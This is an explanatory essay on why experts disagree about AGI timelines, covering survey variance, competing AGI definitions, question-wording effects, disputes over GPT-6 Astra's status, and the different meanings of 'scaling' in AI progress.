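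Who answers a survey can affect the forecast date even more than the definition does. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its online survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is a higher standard than LEAP's, so the date should be later, but it is about 20 years earlier. The most likely explanation is that a survey run by the group behind *AI 2027* attracts people who already expect fast progress.

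### Unsure, or in disagreement?

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure one typical expert is, who wouldn't be very surprised if AGI came in either year. It isn't a range that contains half of the experts. The distance between experts' middle dates shows how much they disagree, and it can be small even when each expert is very unsure, or large when each is fairly confident.

Statisticians separate the two by working with variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a forecast spreads around its centre. The rule is:

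total variance = the average of the experts' own variances + the variance of their central forecasts

Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI centres on 2035 and another's on 2045, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each forecast then has a variance of 25. The two centres each lie 5 years from their midpoint, 2040, so their variance is also 25. The total variance is 50, half from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement.

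Now suppose that both experts are less sure, with standard deviations of 10 years. The average of their own variances rises to 100, while the variance of the centres is still 25. Individual uncertainty then accounts for 100 out of 125, or 80%. The share due to disagreement falls to 20% only because each expert is less sure, since their central dates are still ten years apart.

Murphy and colleagues applied this rule to LEAP. They fitted a probability curve to each expert's three numbers and combined the curves into one, as if someone picked an expert at random and then drew a result from that expert's curve. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

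LEAP's experts hold different views, and each is also uncertain about their own forecast. Disagreement between them accounts for 51% of the variance. When variance is split evenly between disagreement and individual uncertainty in a large panel, the central forecasts of two experts picked at random typically differ by about 1.4 times a typical expert's standard deviation. Disagreement would account for a much larger share if the experts formed two confident camps. For example, if half centred on 2030 and half on 2060, all with standard deviations of 5 years, the share would be 90%.

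An even split doesn't reveal whether the central forecasts form two clusters or a smooth spread, since both could produce the same variance.

The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement also changes with the question and the date. For the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, individual uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. The total standard deviation grows from 5.7 percentage points to 22 over those five years, which implies that individual uncertainty grows from about 5 points to 16 and disagreement from about 3 points to 15. So experts nearly agree about the present and disagree more about later years. The joint essay by the two opposing groups had the same pattern.

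Drug discovery fits the pattern less well. Disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance in forecasts for 2027 and 2030, and for 52% in forecasts for 2040. Perhaps experts already disagree about how many such drugs are on the way, and all of them become unsure when they look 15 years ahead.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers had only three numbers for each expert's curve, so they had to assume the rest of its shape, including the extremes, which strongly affect variance. The calculation also leaves out questions that asked only for a probability, such as the one about the Millennium Prize Problems. The first three waves covered subjects like drug sales and driverless taxis, so the 49% and 51% are not about AGI. If the even split did hold for AGI dates, the middle half of the experts' central dates would span very roughly 26 years, the same as the gap between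 2039 and 2065.

### Forecasts for a fixed pace of progress

Some disagreement about the effects of AI may really be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In two later survey waves, respondents predicted what would happen if progress by 2030 were slow or rapid, which helps to separate the two kinds of disagreement. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

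In wave 9, from May and June 2026, experts answered questions about harm, including the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Without either assumption, experts gave a 2% chance by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

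The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of wave 10, which was about benefits and took place in June and July. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% in recent decades. Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly changed between the scenarios.

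An enthusiast and a sceptic could both accept all of these figures and still argue about the future of medicine and the economy, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve over the next few years. The enthusiast expects the rapid scenario and the sceptic expects the slow one.

However, the medians don't show that this is the full explanation. In Wave 9, panelists considering the same scenario still disagreed in their written explanations about whether AI would kill so many people. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

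The public disagreed with the experts more about harm than about most of the earlier questions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

Another survey asked AI researchers about their preferences instead of their forecasts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That majority includes both people who want a slower pace and people who want a halt. Like the laboratory employees' statement on pacing AI, the result gives little information about their forecasts.

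### Are the forecasts moving closer together?

The best evidence on whether forecasts have narrowed comes from a question that LEAP asked twice. In the first wave, in mid-2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels. LEAP repeated the question nine months later, in wave 8, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

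Experts and superforecasters moved closer together. The average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

It is less clear whether the experts moved closer to *one another*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% ended more than one level higher, and 11% ended more than one level lower. These figures don't show whether the people who made the larger changes moved towards the middle or away from it.

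The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. This is a more promising sign of growing agreement, but a group's forecasts can spread out even as more of its members choose the same favourite. Suppose three of ten experts favour Level 7, four favour Level 8 and three favour Level 9. Nine months later, five favour Level 8 and the other five favour Levels 6, 7, 9, 10 and 10. Support for Level 8 has grown and the average has risen by 0.2, but the forecasts now range over five levels instead of three. Comparing the spread of the 264 people's forecasts in the two waves would show whether they moved closer together.

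Experts' dates for AGI have mostly moved in the same direction at the same time. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date in surveys of AI researchers for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier (80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines*). FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, tracked the published dates of well-known forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Many, including Amodei and the community of the forecasting site Metaculus, moved them later over the following year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

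## How much do differing definitions of AGI change the answers?

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI as LEAP defined it. Under another common definition, the same experts might have given a date decades earlier or later, or said that AGI already exists. So before comparing two experts' dates, we need to know which definition each used and how much a different definition could change the answer.

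### What the main definitions require

The term AGI began as a name for an ambition, with no threshold attached. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, for AI that rivals the human brain and could be used almost anywhere industrial or military operations need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Some researchers thought the field had become too focused on single tasks, such as playing games, and wanted it to return to building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it made everyone else's research look trivial (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*).

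The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues objected that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. They also pointed out that a system earns nothing until somebody deploys it, so a law or safety rule could delay AGI under this definition even if the technology were ready.

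A deeper problem is that economically valuable work changes over time. Highly trained monks copied manuscripts by hand until printing presses did it better. Togelius (2025) argues that if we read the economic definition literally, we have already reached AGI several times, because machines have repeatedly taken over the work that was valuable at the time. A forecaster who uses the charter's definition therefore has to say which year's jobs count.

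OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a cruder definition in their agreement, under which AGI was AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be verified, but it measures commercial success more than a system's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the iPhone also earns billions without being generally intelligent. A system that could do any human job would not count as AGI under this definition if its maker gave it away.

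Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. They rate a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with people. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one matches the 90th percentile. The levels above those are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging and thought no public system had reached Competent.

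They also placed other people's definitions on this scale. Two researchers who announced in 2023 that AGI was already here were describing the Emerging level. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional. So two people who say "AGI" can mean systems three levels apart.

To make AGI testable, Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapt the test batteries psychologists use on people. Their tests cover ten areas, including reasoning, vision, speed and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

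Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who warns about the dangers of powerful AI, co-authored the same definition of AGI. Their agreement is encouraging, though it did not commit them to a date for AGI's arrival.

The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90%, yet forget everything it learned at work. The weights are also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, recognizes that this kind of definition draws on a century of research on human testing. However, it asks for disclosure of how the developers adapted and weighted the tests for AI, because psychologists did not make those decisions.

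METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also uses work as the standard but leaves out physical jobs. Its short briefing *AGI* defines an AGI as a system that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work", meets an expert standard and can handle complicated projects lasting months.

The table compares these definitions with the one LEAP gave its forecasters.

| Definition | Physical work | Cost | Reliability | Learning on the job | Actual deployment |
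|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Not mentioned | Only as part of outperforming people | Not mentioned | Arguably needed |
| $100 billion in profit | Not needed | Only through its effect on profit | Only as far as customers insist | Not needed | Needed in practice |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Not needed | Not mentioned | Needed for a high enough rating | Needed | Not needed |
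| Hendrycks and colleagues | Excluded | Not mentioned | Tests for made-up answers | Tests for lasting memory | Not needed |
| METR | Excluded | Not mentioned | Expert standard | Not mentioned, but long projects probably need it | Unclear, since "automates" could mean "could automate" |
| LEAP | Excluded | At most five times human cost | Must beat strong professionals on 90% of a job's tasks | Not mentioned | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |

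Most of these definitions leave out physical work, so robots cause less of the confusion than people might expect. The definitions differ more on cost and learning. A system that did expert work at 50 times a person's wage could meet METR's definition but fail LEAP's. A system that did most office work but remembered nothing from week to week could make a lot of money and still fail Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

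Definitions of AGI also compare AI with different groups of people. DeepMind's levels above Emerging use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's writing would be compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. LEAP uses professionals who are better than 90% of their peers. In 2026 a different Google DeepMind team, Burnell and colleagues, proposed a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. An AI that wrote better than most of that sample could easily write worse than most journalists.

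Researchers also disagree, less visibly, about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the two. They accept the awkward result that better software around a model makes the model count as more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that tools such as search can disguise a poor memory and create an illusion of general ability. So an AI that looked up everything it needed might do well in the first evaluation and badly in the second, even if both teams agreed about what it could do.

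### How a change of wording moved the date by 69 years

The strongest experiment on wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and gave random groups of them different versions of the questions.

One group of 1,714 respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second group of 774 forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

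Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a single forecast. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance, along with those from two earlier surveys:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two milestones should be close together. Jobs such as surgery and truck driving consist of tasks, so if machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do those jobs too. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give FAOL a similar or higher chance by then.

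Each researcher answered only one version, so none had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But because the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs about AI, and the difference in their answers must have come from the questions.

HLMI covers everything workers do, including deciding what to do next and fitting tasks together. Treating an occupation as more than a set of tasks because it also requires this work might justify a gap of a few years, but it is hard to see how it could justify 69.

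Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but differences between the two versions might have contributed. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing or mathematics. This may have left them thinking about the hardest jobs to automate, while the HLMI group answered about "every task" without picturing any in particular. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

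Some respondents may also have misread the question. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may associate occupations with physical work more than they do tasks. Respondents may also have forecast when employers *would* automate every job, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

In another part of the experiment, the definition stayed the same, but forecasts changed with how the question was asked. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For HLMI, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or about 2040, and the second after 34 years, or about 2057.

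So definitions alone don't explain the 69 years. Many researchers probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, using the examples and numbers in the question. A survey's median date therefore depends partly on how its questions are written. Two surveys with different wording could produce dates 15 years apart even if the people who answered them don't disagree.

Changes over time are safer to interpret when the wording stays the same. The predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the method of asking can't explain that, because both surveys used the same two methods. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 group.

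Researchers still disagreed when they were given the same definition. Their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ranged widely. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their views on its timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

The respondents' 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are poor guides to what researchers think today. Their combined forecast put an even chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away, and AI solved one in less than three. The experiment is still useful because nothing suggests that people have become less sensitive to wording since then.

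### One forecast, two dates

Definitions can also separate people who have thought carefully and know exactly what they expect. Suppose that Priya and Tom agree about what AI will be able to do and when:

| Year | What Priya and Tom both expect |
|---|---|
| 2030 | AI matches a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, including memory |
| 2033 | AI can do nearly all desk work at an expert level, but costs ten times as much as a person |
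| 2036 | The same AI costs less than a person |
| 2040 | Robots can do nearly all physical work better and more cheaply than people |

Priya uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so she says that AGI will arrive in 2030. Tom says 2040, because he uses the word only for what the same paper calls "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Priya and Tom agree on every row of the table, yet a journalist could truthfully report that their dates for AGI are ten years apart. If they had used METR's definition, both would have said 2033. With LEAP's, both would have chosen a date between 2033 and 2036, when the cost falls to five times a person's.

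Lena also expects the 2030 milestone, and she thinks such an AI would speed up research so much that cheap, capable robots would follow by 2032. For her, switching from Priya's definition to Tom's changes the date by only two years.

Lena's case shows that the effect of a definition depends on how fast a person expects AI to progress. For readers who accept the scenario in *AI 2027*, the choice of definition makes little difference to the date, because the scenario's last stages take less than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to top most benchmarks soon but people to stay ahead in many jobs for at least 50 years. For anyone who shares their view, the choice could move the date by half a century. Asking experts how many years they expect between AI meeting one definition and meeting another would reveal this disagreement about the pace of progress, which a single AGI date hides.

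### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about the word "general" in AGI. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that humans are not general at all and that "this concept of general intelligence is complete BS" (Fast Company, 2025). He said that computers beat us at chess, calculators at arithmetic, and other animals at some tasks. LeCun argued that we only seem general to ourselves because we can't imagine the problems that are beyond us.

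Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thought human brains are "in fact extremely general" and that LeCun had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to solve every possible problem. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

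LeCun then narrowed his objection, as Crypto India Magazine reported in *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. He objected to people using "general" when they mean "human-level", because he considers humans highly specialised.

Most of this argument disappears if both men give up the word "general". They could both accept that calculators are better than people at arithmetic and that people can learn an enormous variety of things, from languages to quantum physics. LeCun was comparing what people can learn with all conceivable problems, while Hassabis was comparing people with everything else we know of that can learn.

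They might still disagree about how well a brain, or an AI with similar powers of learning, would cope with problems very unlike those people usually face. They may also want different things from AI research. LeCun later joined other researchers in proposing to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", The Decoder reported. Their survey sorted existing definitions partly by whether they emphasise what a system can *do* or what it can *learn* to do. A laboratory that cares most about learning might choose different projects from one that cares most about doing useful work today.

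Despite their argument in December, the two both said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. They may or may not agree about what is missing, but they agree on a question that matters far more for forecasts than whether human intelligence should be called general.

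### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

This wording was cautious. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Headlines left out much of this caution. One, from Constantin (2026), was *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

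Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had already made a similar announcement that year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents the first time. He may have thought that AGI had already arrived by then, but his grounds had changed, which makes it hard to tell what definition he had in mind.

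Several experts disagreed with OpenAI's claim, and *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) collects some of their objections. Chalmers's test is to drop the contested word and check whether any disagreement remains. It separates the verbal and substantive parts of this dispute fairly well.

Brockman claimed that Astra had reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with people, and that it could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Neither claim depends on how AGI is defined, and none of the critics in the article denied either one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had itself tested Astra and saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In this part of the dispute, the foundation and Brockman seem to agree about the result and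 disagree about what to call it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and vice president at Google, would object that Brockman's date is too late. He told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were clumsy but could attempt almost anything. He had made this argument in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, and Morris and colleagues placed that essay's definition at the Emerging level. Brockman could accept everything the essay says about those early models and still prefer to reserve the term "AGI" for a better model.

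Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Anyone with access to the model can test this. But Brockman never claimed, in the remarks that Information Age reported, that Astra could do everything a child can. Walsh was taking AGI to mean AI that matches *all* human cognitive abilities, and Brockman had already called the term fuzzy. Brockman may well agree with Walsh's prediction.

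A real disagreement is more likely to be about how much the benchmark result shows. Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark and can't by itself show that a system has become a different kind of thing. Stated without the word "AGI", the question is whether an AI that does well on ARC-AGI-3 will also do well on unfamiliar work outside it. People who answer differently should make different predictions about how well Astra will do when companies give it new jobs, and its performance will show whose predictions were wrong.

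Joscha Bach's objection, which Musser reports, is also partly factual. Bach, one of the early advocates of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, while today's models train on much of the internet. Brockman would hardly dispute how much text the models use, but he and Bach might still disagree about whether a system that learns so inefficiently can cope where data is scarce.

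Johnson also asked why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence when it leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. This question is about which abilities matter, and people with different values will answer it differently, so neither banning the term "AGI" nor any fact about Astra would settle it.

The argument might have been more productive if both sides had used a published definition. OpenAI's charter offered one, but in his reported remarks Brockman did not say whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as that definition requires. Hendrycks and colleagues had a more detailed test, but in August 2026 their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was announcing the era of AGI, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

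### Why vagueness matters more as the target gets nearer

A vague idea of AGI caused little trouble for 20 years. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that vagueness does more damage as AGI gets closer, and Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's workshop report, explains why in detail.

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which from far away looks like a single spot that people can usefully point to. When the best AI could sort post by zip code or detect credit card fraud, every definition of AGI described something vastly more capable. By 2026, Toner argues, AI was inside the cloud. The term no longer indicated a direction, because AI had met some people's definitions and was well short of others'.

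The two milestones in Priya and Tom's table are dated 2030 and 2040. In 2000, they would have been 30 and 40 years away, and a government would probably have done nothing about either. In 2029, they will be one year and 11 years away, so a minister who hears "AGI is coming" will need to know which one the speaker means.

This wouldn't matter if AI improved evenly. Toner imagines AI rising from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, in which case it would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Real systems are very uneven. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing memories. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the longer the wait is likely to be between meeting the first definition and meeting the last.

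By the time Toner wrote, serious people had announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. Toner therefore recommends naming the specific development that would change things. Someone worried about runaway progress would talk about fully automated AI research, or about AI that is as adaptable as people if the worry is permanent mass unemployment. A third possible milestone is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans to supply its energy or chips.

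People can still misunderstand more specific wording. Toner cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that people can interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. Such phrases are common in definitions of AGI. "Virtually all" could leave out one task in 20 or one in 1,000, and the last few tasks may take decades.

### When a shared word hides disagreement

Clearer definitions would show that some experts agree more than they seem to, and that others agree less. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus", in which sharing a term gives people "a false impression of consensus about goals". As the public hears "AGI" more often, the term becomes familiar, and people start to assume that researchers know what AGI is and agree on building it. They then stop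 asking what AI research should be for.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about goals, but the same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose two experts both predict AGI in 2040, one using Priya's definition and the other using Tom's, and both expect ten years to pass between the two milestones. The expert using Priya's definition expects robots to do nearly all physical work in 2050, and the other expects it in 2040. Their forecasts for both milestones are ten years apart, but a survey that asked only for the date of "AGI" would record them as agreeing.

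A reader might make the opposite mistake about Priya and Tom, assuming they disagree because they gave different dates, when they agreed about everything. Without the definitions, nobody can tell which mistake they are making.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think it would be enough for everyone to adopt one definition of AGI. In their view, people define AGI differently partly because they want different things from AI. A company that sells office software has reason to define it by paid work, while a psychologist has reason to define it by mental abilities. The researchers compare AGI with privacy and fairness, whose meanings people also dispute because they hold different values. They would like the field to treat such disagreements as worth discussing, and to pursue several specific goals rather than a single vague one.

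A forecaster can accept much of this and still use definitions. LEAP's panelists only had to understand its definition well enough to give a date, whether or not they agreed that it captures what matters about intelligence. A panelist who cares more about memory or robots could have given a separate date for each. The drawback is that a list of dates for six milestones makes a poor headline, and readers who want to know when "AGI" will arrive may turn to someone who offers a single year.

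## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about scaling?

Like "AGI", "scaling" is ambiguous. It means improving AI by using more of some input, but people rarely say which one. If one researcher says scaling has stalled and another says it works better than ever, they may be talking about different inputs.

### Four meanings of "scaling"

In its oldest sense, scaling means using a larger model, more text, or both in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, scaling pretraining was the biggest cause of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

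Scaling can also mean doing more reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths puzzles, and developers adjust it to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In 2024 OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-4o into o1, which got 70% on a test of PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing.

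People also use "scaling" to mean giving a finished model more computing power for each answer, so that it can think for longer. When OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems rose steadily. A developer pays for training once, but the extra thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

OpenAI has used "scaling" for more than one of these. When it announced GPT-4.5 in 2025, it wrote of "scaling two complementary paradigms", meaning pretraining and reasoning.

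The fourth meaning is the broad thesis that more computing power plus ordinary algorithmic improvement will be enough for AGI. Researchers tend to overestimate how many of their colleagues believe this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses "algorithmic improvement" to mean anything that lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that each year developers use about four times as much computing power for training, and better methods make it about three times as effective. These gains multiply, so together they are equivalent to using about twelve times as much computing power each year.

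People who hold the broad thesis aren't committed to any particular method, which makes the thesis hard to refute. Suppose that in 2023 Sara says scaling will never produce a model that can answer PhD-level science questions, and Luis says it will. Sara uses "scaling" to mean larger versions of GPT-4, while Luis uses it to mean more computing power and whatever improvements researchers find along the way. When o1 appears, both say they were right, and each has a case under their own definition.

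### Diminishing returns and steady progress

Experts can also agree on the meaning of "scaling", and on the facts, but describe those facts in ways that sound incompatible. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. A simple one for pretraining is:

L = E + A × C^(−0.05)

A model's average error when it predicts text, L, can be written as L = E + A × C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation used to train it. E is the error that no model can remove, since nobody can predict every word that a person will write. The second term is the reducible error, and the constant A sets its size.

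Ten to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89, so ten times as much computation leaves 89% of the reducible error, a cut of about 11%. Suppose that the reducible error starts at 100, that the first training run costs $1 million, and that cost rises in line with computation:

| Cost of training | Reducible error | Fall from the previous row | Fall per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | | |
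| $10 million | 89.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| $100 million | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| $1 billion | 70.8 | 8.6 | 0.0096 |
| $10 billion | 63.1 | 7.7 | 0.0009 |

Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same 11%, so an engineer looking at the second column will see steady progress. An investor looking at the last column will see severely diminishing returns, because each extra million dollars reduces the error by about an eleventh as much as it did one row earlier. Both are describing the same curve, and both should accept that halving the error takes about a million times as much computation.

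Progress is steady over *time* only if computation keeps growing. If computation quadruples every year, the reducible error falls by about 7% a year. 80,000 Hours expects developers to run into limits on money and researchers around 2030. So two people who accept the same formula can still disagree about 2035 because they have a substantive disagreement about the economy, namely whether investors will keep paying.

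The formula also doesn't measure how useful a lower error is. An 11% cut might bring a valuable new ability or nothing that users notice. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" both need a scale that AI capability lacks, one on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature.

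### How pretraining slowed while progress continued

In 2024 and 2025, people who thought AI was stalling often pointed to pretraining. OpenAI's own figures later confirmed that something had slowed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published results for the company's base models (the models as they stand after pretraining) going back to GPT-3.5.

The measure was log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means better predictions. A score of 0.9, for example, means that the model typically gave the correct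 token a probability of about 40%.

OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. So the claims "pretraining is slowing" and "progress is continuing" were both true.

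The separate claim that pretraining has stopped working conflicts with the evidence. 80,000 Hours argues that companies scaled pretraining more slowly because newer methods offered better value. Improvement from pretraining has since sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

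The size of the change is less certain. OpenAI tested the models on a small collection of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. The graph also shows dates instead of computation, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like a version that separates the two.

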